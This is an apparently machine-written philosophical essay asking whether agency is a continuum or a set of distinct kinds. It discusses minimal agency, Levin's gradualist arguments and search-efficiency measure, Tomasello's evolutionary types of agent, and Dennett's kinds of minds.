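# Is agency one continuum or a set of distinct kinds, and can non-human agents become persons?

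## What an agent is, and what it means for agency to have degrees or kinds

In philosophy, an agent is a being that can act, and agency is the capacity to act. Philosophers long discussed agency almost only in adult humans, who form plans and can explain why they carry them out. Biologists now also apply the word to single cells, psychologists to infants, economists and lawyers to firms, and computer scientists to software. People who accept this wider use disagree about what it means. Some think all these things have the same property in different amounts, so that agency runs along a continuum from bacteria to human adults. Others think the word covers several distinct kinds of thing that only look alike from outside. Another dispute is whether a non-human being could become a person by gaining more agency, or agency of the right kind.

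Ferrero (2022), in *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Agency*, separates mere happenings, such as the motions of galaxies, from doings, which have some point and belong to someone or something. Doings seem to include cases as different as a bacterium swimming towards a higher concentration of sugar, a two-year-old dragging a chair to the kitchen counter to reach a biscuit, a company closing one factory and opening another where wages are lower, and a chess program giving up a bishop to win a queen two moves later. Ferrero does not start with a definition of agency, because quick definitions are either uninformative or too broad. For example, if an agent is whatever makes things happen, the sun is an agent when it causes sunburn.

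### Intentional action and its limits

Most philosophers of action have worked from a definition that goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) and Donald Davidson (1963). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes this standard conception as taking intentional action as basic. A being is an agent if it can act intentionally, and acting intentionally is closely tied to acting for a reason. Something done unintentionally also counts as an action if the same event was intentional under another description. For example, someone who intentionally turns on a light may alert a burglar without meaning to. Alerting the burglar is still their action, because it is the same event as turning on the light.

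The conception usually comes with a causal theory, on which an event is an intentional action if the right mental states (a desire, a belief, an intention) cause it in the right way. The two-year-old wants the biscuit and believes that the chair will bring it within reach. The desire and the belief make sense of dragging the chair, and they also cause it. The theory includes "in the right way" because of cases like Davidson's climber, who intends to loosen his hold on the rope to be rid of the man hanging from it. The intention unnerves him so much that his grip slips, and he has not acted even though his intention caused the slip.

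Beliefs and desires represent things (the child's belief is about a chair), so they are harder to attribute to simpler creatures. Davidson thought that only beings with language have such states, which would exclude all non-human animals and make the two-year-old a doubtful case. Other philosophers ascribe beliefs and desires to animals wherever that best explains their behaviour, but it can be hard to tell when it does. Kim Sterelny has argued that a drive, a more basic mechanism that need not represent anything, sometimes explains behaviour as well as a desire would. Few people would credit the bacterium with a belief about sugar. The difficulty also arises with humans, since a practised driver or an improvising jazz musician does a great deal without any evident reasoning from beliefs and desires.

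Defenders of the standard theory reply that habitual movements usually serve some longer-term intention (the driver is on the way to work). They can also say that the theory was only ever meant to explain intentional agency, which is one central kind, and that there are more basic kinds beneath it. Narrowing the theory this way is reasonable, but it leaves unexplained what makes the basic kinds agency at all. In *Agency*, Pacherie (2026) makes the general complaint that philosophers who start from intentional action find it difficult to give a positive account of anything more elementary.

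Even people who accept the standard theory disagree about whether the chess program acts. They could do so while agreeing about every move it will make, because they disagree about what it takes to have beliefs and desires. Daniel Dennett holds that it is right to ascribe these to a system when doing so predicts its behaviour well, and a chess program easily meets that test. Realists about the mind also require internal states that really represent the board.

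### Minimal agency

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) proposes three conditions for minimal agency, the least that a system must do to count as an agent. The first is individuality, which means that the system distinguishes itself from its surroundings without needing an observer to draw the boundary. The second is interactional asymmetry, which means that the system is itself an active source of its interaction with its environment. The third is normativity, which means that the system's activity can succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the system and not from an observer.

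Each of the three conditions rules something out. A gas in a container is not an individual, because the container sets its limits. A cell undergoing passive osmosis is an individual and may benefit from the flow, but the flow is not the cell's doing. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from that person's own body but serve no goal. When a cat warms her kitten, the warmth meets the kitten's need, but the mother does the warming. A bacterium that steers itself along a chemical gradient, in a way that depends on its metabolism, meets all three conditions.

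Asymmetry turns out to be hard to pin down. Spending energy cannot be the criterion, since a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work and still acts. Statistical influence has problems too. A person who dives off a cliff and a person who falls off it are in much the same physical situation for most of the way down. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore describe the relation with three equations:

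$$\frac{dS}{dt}=F_Q(S,E) \qquad \frac{dE}{dt}=G_Q(S,E) \qquad \Delta p=H_T(S)$$

Here $S$ is the state of the system, $E$ the state of the environment, and $Q$ the set of conditions under which the two affect each other. The equations for $S$ and $E$ have the same form. The asymmetry is in the equation for $p$, the part of $Q$ that the system can affect. Over some interval $T$, the system changes $p$, which the environment typically does not. The diver's leg muscles replace one set of conditions (standing on rock) with another (falling through air). Gravity causes the fall, but the dive is still an action. The three philosophers admit that this account of asymmetry is incomplete.

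In their full definition, an agent is a network of processes, each of which depends on others in the network and would run down without them, and the network adjusts its exchanges with its surroundings in ways that help keep it going. The bacterium's basic goal is to go on existing, and it can pursue that goal without an inner picture of it.

Sources disagree about whether anything artificial qualifies as an agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents metabolic self-maintenance as part of the definition and concludes that artificial systems fall short even of minimal agency. The original definition is looser, because it treats life as sufficient for agency but not necessary. It also allows the processes in the network to be patterns of brain activity or social habits, which leaves some room for a company to qualify. *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*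 (Longin, 2020) goes much further and argues that AI systems in general meet all three conditions: their hardware or software sets them apart, they spend computing resources on their interactions, and they pursue the goals that engineers programmed into them. The last claim fails under the definition as it stands, because the normativity condition excludes goals that come entirely from a programmer. When a chess program loses, for example, nothing in the program starts to break down, and only the people who wanted it to win have reason to care.

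### Goals, representations and a small robot

A definition of agency built around self-maintenance fits companies awkwardly. List and Pettit (2011), who argue in *Group agency* that organised groups can be agents over and above their members, use a different definition. As Pauer-Studer (2016) sets it out in *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency*, something is an agent if and only if it has states that represent how things are, states that motivate it, and the capacity to process both and act on that basis. An agent under this definition need not be alive, conscious or able to use language.

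*Five elements of group agency* (Pettit 2023) describes a simple robot whose one goal is to set objects upright on a flat surface such as a table top. Its sensors scan the glasses, cups and bottles. When a bottle lies on its side, the robot wheels over, grips it and lifts it, adjusting its movements to the bottle's size, shape, distance and direction. The robot can misjudge the bottle's position in bad lighting, or get the position right but knock the bottle to the floor. It is still an agent as long as it is reliable under normal conditions.

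A sunflower reliably turns to follow the sun, but Pettit denies that it is an agent because it copes with so little variation in its circumstances. He applies the same test to groups. Strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child act together. But if the child had been on a crumbling cliff instead, their response would have depended on whatever plan those individuals happened to think of, rather than on anything about the group as such. A corporation, by contrast, has standing procedures for deciding what to do across a wide range of situations.

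The sun's angle varies, and so does the position of a bottle, so the definition depends on how much variation is enough. Pettit requires variations that are "intuitively" more significant than those the sunflower has to cope with. The lower limit of agency is therefore a matter of degree, even though the definition seems to sort things cleanly into agents and non-agents.

Pauer-Studer objects on other grounds that the account explains the robot's movements without making it an agent in the full sense. She thinks that talk of its beliefs and desires is only metaphor, and that an agent must be able to consider whether it has reason to act on a desire. The robot does not choose its program, whereas a person or a group has to choose how to reach decisions and can choose badly. But requiring this kind of reflection would exclude the two-year-old as well as the robot, and the words "in the full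 sense" leave room for a lesser sense in which both are agents. The metaphor objection works against anyone who thinks the robot believes things as people do, but Pettit's account does not require this, because he allows many kinds of representation to guide an agent.

The three definitions sort the opening cases differently:

| | Standard theory | Minimal agency | List and Pettit's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
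| Bacterium | No | Yes | Probably, if a chemical trace of recent sugar levels is a representation |
| Two-year-old | Yes, unless belief takes full command of a language | Yes | Yes |
| Company | Only if a group can have beliefs and desires | Perhaps, if its routines sustain one another | Yes |
| Chess program | Yes for Dennett, doubtful for realists | No | Yes, within the small world of the board |

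The definition in the last column is the most useful for comparing all four. By this definition, an agent is a system that has goals and some representation of its surroundings, and whose actions depend on both. It rules out the fewest candidates and leaves open whether they differ in degree or in kind.

### Four claims in one

The statement that agency is a continuum can mean at least four things:

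- Agents can have more or less agency.
- One scale ranks all agents.
- The scale has no gaps, meaning no point at which a new kind of agent begins.
- Entities move up the scale as they develop.

An argument for one of these claims does not establish the others, as everyday examples show. As water cools, its temperature falls smoothly towards zero degrees Celsius. Only at zero do the molecules lock into a crystal, and the water, which took the shape of its glass, now keeps a shape of its own. A change of degree has produced a difference of kind. A half-frozen bucket is no counterexample, because it holds some ice and some water, not a third substance halfway between them. Water also has no tendency to develop into ice. It freezes if the air is cold enough and otherwise stays liquid.

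Legal majority is a different case because it sets a sharp line on age, which increases continuously. In many countries, a girl becomes an adult in law on her eighteenth birthday, when she can sign contracts that would not have bound her the day before. Legislators needed a line and drew one at a point where nothing in the person, including her judgment, changes abruptly. Majority also has no degrees, so a woman of forty is no more of an adult in law than a woman of nineteen.

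A single ranking can fail too, even when everyone agrees that something comes in degrees. Some people are fitter than others, but whether a sprinter is fitter overall than a marathon runner depends on how we weigh speed against endurance. Agency may well be like this. In *Representation and Agency*, Shea treats unity of purpose as one dimension along which systems become more agentive, and better mechanisms for representing goals and calculating how to reach them as another. A company with excellent planners but departments that work against each other would rank high on planning and low on unity. If a three-year-old plans further ahead than a two-year-old, that is evidence that agents can have more or less of something, but not evidence about how to rank the company against a crow.

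The claim about development needs care because "moving up" can describe a child growing, a lineage evolving, or only the order in which a philosopher arranges examples. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) traces agency from self-maintaining protocells to human autonomy, but no individual protocell became a human. Children matter so much to the argument because a child goes through the last part of that sequence while remaining the same individual.

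### Thresholds, types and stages

A difference of *degree* is a difference in how much of something two agents have. A *threshold* is a point on a scale at which a status begins, whether or not anything else changes there, such as the age of legal adulthood. A *type* of agent is a category whose members control their behaviour in the same way, however much they achieve by it, so a skilled agent and an inept one can be of the same type. A *stage* is a type that an entity belongs to for part of its growth before it passes to the next. For example, a tadpole breathes through gills and the frog it becomes breathes through lungs, which is not a difference of degree. Stages do not need sharp boundaries, since the change from tadpole to frog takes weeks and passes through intermediate forms.

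Writers on agency do not always distinguish degrees from kinds. Longin calls his proposal gradual, but he describes a discrete scale, with a separate set of criteria for each kind of agency. He puts the kinds in order but gives no reason to think that the steps between them are small. Barandiaran and colleagues allow that normativity can be stronger or weaker, and they also find qualitative transitions in how living things deal with space. On one hypothesis, honeybees return to the hive by matching a remembered sequence of views, without measuring distance. Some insects, birds and mammals do use distances, and humans also have an abstract, symbolic idea of space. The two claims are consistent, because the same series can include both changes of degree and changes of kind, as when cooling water freezes.

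*Two Kinds of Purposive Action* (2001) defends the view that some purposive actions happen without any awareness of reasons, while others happen because the agent is aware of reasons for them, and that the two need different explanations. Even if this is right, one human being may perform both kinds of action, so the distinction does not by itself divide agents into types. A later stage or a more complex type of agency also does not have to be a better one. Ferrero treats whether it is better as a separate question.

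Three more terms concern the moral standing of agents. A *moral agent* is a being that can act rightly or wrongly and has to answer for what it does. A *moral patient* is a being whose treatment matters for its own sake, so that others can wrong it. A *person* has the standing to make claims on others, who can hold that person responsible, though accounts differ on what confers this standing. An agent need not be all of these. A dog that chases someone down the street may have its reasons, as Ferrero remarks, but nobody could sensibly ask it to justify itself, whereas a human pursuer owes an answer. Most people would still agree that we can wrong the dog. A newborn baby is a moral patient well before it is much of an agent. The robot that sets bottles upright is an agent by List and Pettit's definition, but hardly anyone would think we could wrong it.

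## The argument that agency is continuous

The most developed case for a continuum of agency comes from Michael Levin, a developmental biologist at Tufts University who studies how cells cooperate to build and repair bodies. Levin (2022), in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, argues that no line separates real agents from systems that only look like agents. He mostly writes about cognition, which for him covers any processing between perception and action, but he makes the same argument about preferences, goals and agency. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

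1. No parent without agency has offspring that suddenly has it, because evolution works by small modifications over many generations.
2. Every adult developed from a single cell, and at no moment did an embryo without preferences turn sharply into an animal with them.
3. Engineers can build hybrids between any two forms, even if one of them is supposedly an agent and the other is not.
4. So no line divides agents from everything else.

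Levin needs the premise about hybrids because evolution could have left gaps, for example if every creature halfway between two living species died out. He asks us to imagine a human brain that steers an assistive device through electrodes, a system that is 95% human and 5% robotic. He also imagines a robot with some cultured human brain cells on board, which is 5% human and 95% robotic. If engineers can make every percentage in between, Levin sees no place to draw the line. Researchers have already made some hybrids by connecting animal brains to robots, and a plate of neurons has learned to control a flight simulator. These experiments show that nervous tissue adapts to strange bodies, but nobody has built the whole series.

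In an interview with Thought Economics, Levin also argues that the burden of proof falls on anyone who believes in sharp categories. Each of us began as "a little blob of chemicals" and ended up talking about hopes and dreams, so he thinks a continuum is the null hypothesis, the assumption to keep until evidence overturns it. He is happy to name regions of the continuum, as long as nobody mistakes the names for boundaries.

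### Heaps and the first mammal

Arguments from the lack of a sharp boundary are old. Taking one grain of sand from a heap leaves a heap, so it seems that taking grains one at a time could never destroy it, even when only one grain is left. *Concepts Without Boundaries* gives the version about baldness, in which losing one hair never makes anyone bald, so it seems that losing any number of hairs couldn't either. We know this conclusion is false, but it is hard to say where the reasoning goes wrong.

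Levin's premises have the same form, with a generation, a moment of growth or one per cent of robotics in place of a hair. It is fairly safe to conclude from them that nobody can identify the step at which agency begins. (Some philosophers think there is an exact boundary between bald and not bald, but that we can't find it.) But it doesn't follow that agents and non-agents never differ in kind, any more than the paradox shows that someone with a full head of hair is slightly bald. A Stanford University handout on vagueness quotes the linguist Barbara Partee's remark that probably almost every predicate is vague to some degree, so if a vague boundary were enough to rule out a category, we would have hardly any categories left.

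*Rings and Bridges* (Pollack 2006) sets out a similar argument about mammals, which Dennett discussed in *Freedom Evolves* (2003). Its premises are that every mammal has a mammal for a mother and that there have been only finitely many mammals. But if the first premise is true, even one mammal would need an endless line of mammal mothers behind it, so there can't have been any mammals. Mammals obviously exist, so the argument must contain a mistake, and Vallicella, in *Dennett on the Consequence Argument Against Compatibilism*, says it is the premise about mothers. The line of descent runs back from mammals through therapsids to reptiles, and it includes many animals that are hard to classify as mammals or non-mammals. Mammals came from non-mammals without any mother being noticeably different from her young.

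Pollack uses the example effectively, much as Levin would, against people who think that meaning and thought must have appeared all at once. Richard Dawkins similarly says in Edge that someone who regards every rabbit as a poor copy of an ideal rabbit will not think of rabbits as having non-rabbit ancestors. The same criticism applies to anyone who thinks of agency as an indivisible essence.

However, the example also counts against the stronger conclusion, because mammals are a real group. They have hair and make milk, and their lower jaw has a single bone. Zimmerman (2020), who argues that some ways of classifying things are more natural than others, points out that being a mammal ensures some objective similarity to other mammals. That similarity is compatible with a gradual origin, and so is an exact boundary. A note on biology in Inference (2016) defines mammals as the descendants of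 the most recent common ancestor of all mammals, and hair and milk are only signs by which we recognise them. That definition draws a line at a point where no trait changed suddenly. Agency can't be defined by ancestry if robots are to be candidates, but the mammal case shows that a category can develop gradually and still have an exact boundary.

The analogy's support for Levin is also limited. Dennett wanted to show that free choices can grow out of events that were not up to anyone. Vallicella accepts the analogy for mammals but objects that Dennett never explains how freedom could arise in the same way. The same objection applies to agency. The mammal example shows that a property can arise without a first bearer, but we need separate evidence that agency did.

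Dennett, who wrote an essay with Levin, combined gradualism with differences of kind. He rejected giant leaps in the evolution of the mind, but Dennett (2018) also defends what he calls "landmark differences" between minds. For example, creatures that learn from reward differ from creatures that try out an action in imagination before risking it. He contrasts this with a view he attributes to Darwin and the psychologist B. F. Skinner, that one sort of learning, suitably extended, could lead from fish to humans. *Freedom Evolves*, as quoted in Reason's *Pulling Our Own Strings*, even describes human freedom as "distinct from all other biological conditions" and found only in our species. Dennett may have been wrong about freedom, but his position is consistent, and Levin's premises about ancestry don't refute it.

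### Gradual change with abrupt results

The premise about embryos is hard to assess because a continuous process can have discrete results. The cooling water in the previous section is one example, and planarian flatworms, from Levin's own field, are another. These worms can regrow a whole body from a fragment. Voltage varies continuously, but its pattern across the worm's tissue helps to determine how many heads the worm makes, which is a whole number. Researchers disturbed this pattern by targeting ion channels, or the junctions through which cells pass electrical signals to each other, and got worms with no head, one head or two. When they cut up the abnormal worms again, with no further treatment, the pieces kept regenerating the abnormal number of heads, although their genes were normal.

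The heads show that a gradual cause doesn't always have a gradual result, so the embryo's gradual growth leaves open whether its way of controlling behaviour also changes gradually. They aren't evidence that agency appears abruptly.

Levin's wording allows for this. He accepts that there are great transitions in cognitive capacity and says only that nobody has shown them to be binary, or rapid compared with an agent's lifetime. A slow transition can still produce a difference in kind. A caterpillar rebuilds most of its brain as it becomes a moth, and some of its memories survive. It's the same individual throughout, but the moth has a different body to control and different things to do with it. Dennett described childhood in similar terms in an interview with Publishers Weekly (2003). He said that small children are not yet capable of full moral agency and that not everybody completes the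 transition to it. He wanted a natural explanation of the transition instead of a miraculous one, but did not doubt that the transition occurs.

How much the hybrids prove depends on where someone draws the line. They are a problem for the view that only living or evolved things have preferences of their own, while software only acts as if it does. A defender of that view has to say how many living cells a robot needs before it cares about anything. Levin also asks whether fish, single cells, or the mitochondria inside them are supposed to care, and biologists have no agreed answer.

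But if the line depends on how a system controls its behaviour, the percentage of each tissue is the wrong measure. Petrol vapour and air mix in any proportion, but the mixture burns only when vapour makes up roughly 1.4% to 7.6% of it. Similarly, a smooth series of hybrids might contain a fairly abrupt point at which the system starts, for example, to compare possible actions before choosing one. Levin assumes there would be no such point, and only building and testing the series could settle the question.

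This also affects the burden of proof. Many comparative psychologists start from the opposite default, Morgan's canon, by which they don't credit an animal with a higher capacity if a lower one explains its behavior. Levin objects that this guards against seeing minds where there are none but makes researchers more likely to overlook real ones. He is right that both errors are serious, but that doesn't make either default true. Evolution and development give us good reason not to expect a leap between a parent and its child, but much less reason to think that a bacterium and a human being differ only in degree. Someone who claims that they do has as much to prove as someone who denies it.

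### The intentional stance and the axis of persuadability

Levin wants to settle how much agency a system has by experiment, because he doesn't think philosophical argument can. He bases his experiments on a variant of Dennett's *intentional stance*. Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use its material make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume it will work as it was built or evolved to, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring when it's set to. From the intentional stance, we treat it as having beliefs and desires and ask what it would be rational for it to do. We predict a chess program's next move this way, because calculating it from the voltages in the computer would take far too long. Dennett credits the program with beliefs and desires because these predictions succeed.

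Levin cares about control as well as prediction. He places systems along an *axis of persuadability* according to which method of changing their behaviour gives the most effect for the least effort and knowledge. Three cases show how it works:

- **A thermostat.** Someone who wants a warmer room could rewire the heating, but it is much easier to turn the dial. They only need to know that the device works towards a set temperature and that the temperature can be changed. Rewards and arguments would do nothing.
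- **A pigeon.** Suppose we want it to tell videos of dancing from videos of martial arts. Doing this from the bottom up would mean reading the visual signals from its neurons and then driving other neurons to make it walk to a button and press it, which Levin doesn't expect anyone to manage in our lifetimes. But researchers can simply train the bird. The trainer needs no knowledge of its brain, because the bird does most of the work itself.
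- **A person.** A driver who hears that a bridge is closed may take another road, ring ahead and put off lunch. Nobody had to train the driver to do any of these things. One sentence was enough because it gave the driver a reason, and the driver worked out the rest.

A thermos flask is not on the axis at all, since describing it as knowing whether to keep its contents hot or cold adds nothing to thermodynamics. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that there is no line. If talk of goals adds nothing for the thermos and something for the thermostat, we can at least distinguish zero from more than zero. Levin would probably answer that the usefulness of such talk fades out gradually. He suggests that simple circuits like the thermostat's are the "hydrogen atom" of goal-directed activity and that a minimal form of it is present throughout physics, but then the thermos should have a little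 too.

The axis has scientific uses. Biologists usually assume that they can change a gene network only by altering its wiring, for instance through gene therapy. But computer models of these networks can learn by association, a little like Pavlov's dogs, which suggests that doctors might one day train a network with timed pulses of a drug. Researchers who had already decided that genes are mere mechanism would be unlikely to try this.

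It seems much more doubtful that persuadability measures what a system *is*. Suppose a traveller arrives in a village where nobody speaks her language. The villagers can't give her reasons until one of them learns it. She then becomes far more persuadable, although nothing about her has changed. Persuadability would also put a lamp that switches on when someone says "light" alongside a person, since talking is the easiest way to influence both. And someone who keeps a promise despite bribes, threats and clever arguments is hard to move by any method, but few of us would think her less of an agent for it.

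Levin accepts part of this. He says that estimates of agency depend on the observer and also reveal the observer's limits, which answers the traveller example. He could add that the lamp responds to one word and can't follow an argument, so a fuller set of tests would separate it from a person. I think this reply works, but it works because the tests give us evidence about what goes on inside the lamp, which is where it differs from a person. The promise-keeper is harder for him, because her resistance comes from the same capacity that makes her responsive to reasons.

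Rewiring, resetting, training and giving reasons are also four different methods, so someone who believes in distinct kinds of agent could accept the whole axis.

The parts of an agent raise another difficulty. Dennett used to explain an intelligent system by repeatedly dividing it into simpler subsystems, until he reached parts so "dumb" that mechanics could explain them. Gesell and De Brigard (2018) argue that his later view of neurons is in tension with this method, because the division no longer clearly reaches a dumb level. Levin and Dennett (2020), in *Cognition all the way down*, welcome the change and object to biologists who attribute functions to the parts of cells but refuse to attribute purposes to them. Yet Levin also says that anyone who zooms in far enough on an act of decision-making finds only mechanism. These views are consistent if agency depends on the scale at which we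 look, but that makes it even harder to treat a system's position on the axis as a fact about the system alone.

### Measuring search efficiency

Persuadability has no unit. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, propose a number that could put very different organisms on one gradient. They treat intelligence as efficient search and compare the cost of reaching a goal at random with what the organism actually spends:

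$$K=\log_{10}\left(\frac{\tau_{\text{blind}}}{\tau_{\text{agent}}}\right)$$

Here $\tau_{\text{blind}}$ is the expected time or energy needed to reach the goal by random moves, and $\tau_{\text{agent}}$ is the expected time or energy the system needs. A system that does no better than chance has $K=0$, and each additional unit of $K$ means it is ten times more efficient. Before calculating $K$, a researcher has to specify the states the system can be in, its possible moves, the moves that physical limits forbid, how good each state is for the system, and how far ahead it can look. For a fair comparison, the random searcher has to face the same limits and the same time or energy requirements.

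One of their cases is the amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum*, which crawls along a chemical gradient towards food about ten cell lengths (100 micrometres) away. An amoeba moving at random spreads out at 30 to 40 square micrometres a minute, so the blind search takes about

$$\tau_{\text{blind}}\approx\frac{L^2}{D}=\frac{100^2}{30\text{ to }40}\approx 250\text{ to }333\text{ minutes}$$

or 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. A real amoeba needs around 100 seconds. It is therefore 150 to 200 times more efficient than chance, which gives a $K$ between 2.18 and 2.30. Another common formula for random movement halves the blind search time, and $K$ then falls to between 1.88 and 2.00, so the result is fairly robust.

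Their flatworm case is less robust. Barium chloride destroys the worms' heads, but within 37 days they grow new heads that tolerate it, with about 2,700 gene transcripts changed. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that tolerance required a change in just ten of these, and calculate that stem cells trying combinations at random would take around $6\times10^{27}$ seconds. The worm took about $3.2\times10^6$, so $K$ is about 21. They call this a conservative estimate. But with five genes instead of ten, the same calculation gives a $K$ of about 8.6, and it would be lower still if many different combinations worked. Until someone finds out how many genes have to change, the figure of 21 depends mostly on the assumption that it was ten.

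Chis-Ciure and Levin say that $K$ is only as good as its random baseline and has no meaning apart from a particular problem. So we shouldn't conclude that a flatworm is 19 units more intelligent than an amoeba, because the amoeba's score is for a problem about crawling and the flatworm's is for one about genes.

We also can't use $K$ to determine which systems are agents. A boulder that rolls straight to the bottom of a valley gets there much sooner than one that wanders at random, so it would have a positive $K$ if reaching the bottom were its goal. Chis-Ciure and Levin exclude cases like this by requiring that the objectives belong to the system. That's sensible, but it means we have to know whether something has goals before we can calculate its $K$.

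The philosopher Fred Adams has a different objection to this programme. He thinks that real cognition needs representations that can be wrong and that present a thing in one way rather than another, so that someone can think of the morning star without thinking of it as the evening star. On this view, cells can be efficient without thinking. Chis-Ciure and Levin reply by citing the flatworms. A one-headed worm can carry a voltage pattern for two heads, and it grows two if someone cuts it. The pattern stands for the body the worm would build after an injury, not the body it has now. This is good evidence that the tissue stores something like a target, but weaker evidence that it meets the rest of Adams's requirements. Chis-Ciure and Levin admit that $K$ alone does not amount to cognition in his sense.

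### Why Levin rejects a single scale

Levin denies that all agents can be ranked from least to most agency, even though the word "continuum" suggests they can. In the 2022 paper he writes that the degree of cognition "is not a single parameter" and does not produce a ladder of nature with humans at the top. He uses the term as shorthand for the size and shape of a system's capacities in a space with many dimensions.

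Levin compares agents partly by how far their goals reach in space and time, a range he calls the agent's cognitive light cone. A bacterium deals with the next few moments and its immediate surroundings. A rat remembers more and can plan a little, but it can't care about what will happen in the next town in two months. Some people devote their lives to the state of the planet after their death. These three are easy to rank because each exceeds the one before in both space and time. But a migrating bird may be heading for a place thousands of kilometres away that it will reach within weeks, while a gardener plants an oak that will take eighty years to shade a nearby bench. Whose goal is bigger depends on how we weigh distance against time, and Levin's diagram includes no rule for doing so. He also allows for other dimensions, such as the kinds of learning a system is capable of, which would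 make a single ranking even harder.

He tells experimenters to ask "what kind of" cognition a system has as well as how much. His premises about ancestors, embryos and hybrids don't determine the kind, and they are compatible with theories like the psychologist Michael Tomasello's, which sorts agents into types by how they control their behaviour.

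## Types of agent defined by how behaviour is controlled

In *The Evolution of Agency* (2022), the developmental psychologist Michael Tomasello starts from the fact that evolution can't prepare an animal for every situation it might meet. Some animals therefore evolved to work as feedback control systems. Such an animal has a goal, decides how to pursue it in the circumstances, acts, and checks whether the action is working. A thermostat does part of this, but it has only one task and never chooses how to do it.

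On this theory, types of agent differ in their layers of control. A rat that tries another tunnel when it finds one blocked gives stronger evidence of agency than a spider that spins an impressive web, if the spider is following a fixed routine.

### From lizards to human beings

Tomasello's types describe extinct ancestors of human beings, so he uses living animals to represent them. Emptywheel's *Free Will Agency and Evolution* (2023), a blog post on his book, lists these animals. The simplest is *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, which represents animals with no agency. This must mean no *psychological* agency, because the worm manages its exchanges with its surroundings at least as well as a bacterium does and so would qualify for minimal agency.

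Lizards represent the early vertebrates, which were *goal-directed agents*. They added the feedback loop. According to Econlib's *Cooperation Requires Large Brains*, a review of the book, they could set goals and did more than react to stimuli. The evidence is that their behaviour changes with the situation. For example, a lizard stalking a beetle has to adjust its approach when the beetle moves and give up when it flies away.

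Squirrels stand in for the early mammals, which were *intentional agents*. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* (Tomasello, 2022) describes their extra layer as an executive tier that supervises perception and action. This tier lets an animal hold back a strong impulse when acting on it would not help. In a typical test, an animal sees food behind a transparent barrier and has to go round the side instead of reaching straight for it. Intentional agents can also switch strategies for reaching a goal.

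Great apes are *rational agents*, and they have a second executive tier that monitors the animal's decisions. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on uncertainty. In one, a researcher hid a large reward in one of two blue cups and openly put a small reward in a yellow cup. Orangutans that had watched the hiding chose the correct blue cup, while those that had not often settled for the yellow one. Monkeys and a few other mammals also learn to decline problems that are too hard for them, but they usually need hundreds of trials.

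Apes can also look for information they lack. When researchers hid food in one of two tubes, chimpanzees and orangutans that had not seen where it went looked inside before choosing. In a later experiment, apes looked more often when the food was more valuable, and did not look if they had heard it rattle in one of the tubes. This suggests that they were not just following a simple rule such as "search if you haven't seen the food". Several species of non-primate mammal failed to seek information in this way. In another study, apes picked the place where they thought the best food was, and then saw evidence that it might be somewhere else. Many of them went back to check the first place. Tomasello points out that many philosophers would call this kind of checking rational.

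He also thinks apes understand others by attributing to them the states they monitor in themselves. In one experiment, chimpanzees learned that they could see through the lid of a box from one angle but not from another. They later competed for food with a human who was looking from the clear angle, while the lid looked opaque from their own. The chimpanzees avoided the food that the human could see.

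It isn't certain that any of this requires a full second tier. Peter Carruthers and David Williams argue that apes respond to feelings of uncertainty and effort without monitoring their decisions as decisions. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* makes the related point that one process in the brain can monitor another without representing it as a mental process. If this is what apes do, the step from squirrel to chimpanzee is smaller than the word "rational" suggests.

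Human beings are *socially normative agents*. In great apes, the whole feedback loop lies inside one individual, whereas people with a joint goal regulate each other as well as themselves (*Evolutionary foundations of social identity*). Two people carrying a wardrobe downstairs each watch their own feet and tell the other to slow down or lift higher, and someone who lets go to answer the phone owes the other an apology. The evidence comes from children. Emptywheel's *Socially Normative Agency* describes how a child will protest that it isn't fair when a partner breaks the rules of a shared activity, and how the partner usually accepts the complaint and changes course.

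### The same types in childhood

Tomasello (2024) also applies the theory to children in *Agency and Cognitive Development*, proposing that they pass through several of the types as they grow. On this account, babies are goal-directed agents from birth and represent only what is actually the case. At 9 to 12 months they become intentional agents, who can also imagine possibilities, and joint agents, who can pursue a goal with a partner. At 3 to 4 years they become metacognitive agents, who can think about their own thinking, and collective agents, who understand that some things are true or required whatever anyone wants. For example, a one-year-old who has lost a ball can consider that it may be under the sofa or behind the door, and a four-year-old can also realise that she was wrong about where it was.

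He argues that learning can't fully explain these changes, because if it did, children could learn anything at any age. What they can learn depends on a control system that matures, so the types are stages in the sense defined earlier.

Children develop these kinds of control in a different order from the one in which they evolved. Our ancestors became rational agents before they became socially normative ones, but a child can share a goal with a partner two years or more before she can reflect on her own decisions. So shared control can't simply be one more layer on top of the ape's two tiers. A two-year-old has part of what is distinctively human but lacks an adult chimpanzee's ability to reflect on its decisions. This is hard to describe with a single ranking, even one made up of distinct types.

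### Dennett's creatures and five kinds of brain

Dennett set out his landmark differences between minds in *Kinds of Minds* (1996), which sorts creatures by how they find out which behaviour works. According to the summary in *Transitions in cognitive evolution* (Barron, Halina and Klein, 2023), *Darwinian* creatures adapt only by natural selection, *Skinnerian* creatures add conditioning, *Popperian* creatures add an internal model of the world, and *Gregorian* creatures add language and learning from others.

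Thin ice on a pond illustrates the differences between these types. Darwinian creatures with an inborn tendency to walk on thin ice drown, and fewer of the next generation have that tendency. A Skinnerian creature falls in once and stays away afterwards. A Popperian creature imagines the ice breaking and doesn't step on it. A Gregorian creature reads a warning sign that someone else put up after an accident the creature never saw.

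Barron and colleagues think that lists of abilities like these tend to pick out whatever strikes human beings as important. They classify nervous systems by *control flow*, the route that information takes from the senses to movement, and find five architectures:

- A *decentralised* system, such as a jellyfish's, is a net of nerve cells without a brain. Senses and muscles interact locally.
- A *centralised* system, such as a flatworm's or a nematode's, has a brain that collects information and sends out commands, mostly in one direction.
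- A *recurrent* system, such as an insect's, feeds results back to earlier steps. A signal can stay active for a while, which gives the insect a working memory.
- A *laminated* system has many recurrent subsystems that work in parallel and affect one another. Vertebrates and cephalopods (octopuses, squid and their relatives) have this kind.
- A *reflective* system can represent its own control flow and change it, a little like a computer program that rewrites its own code. Only humans have it.

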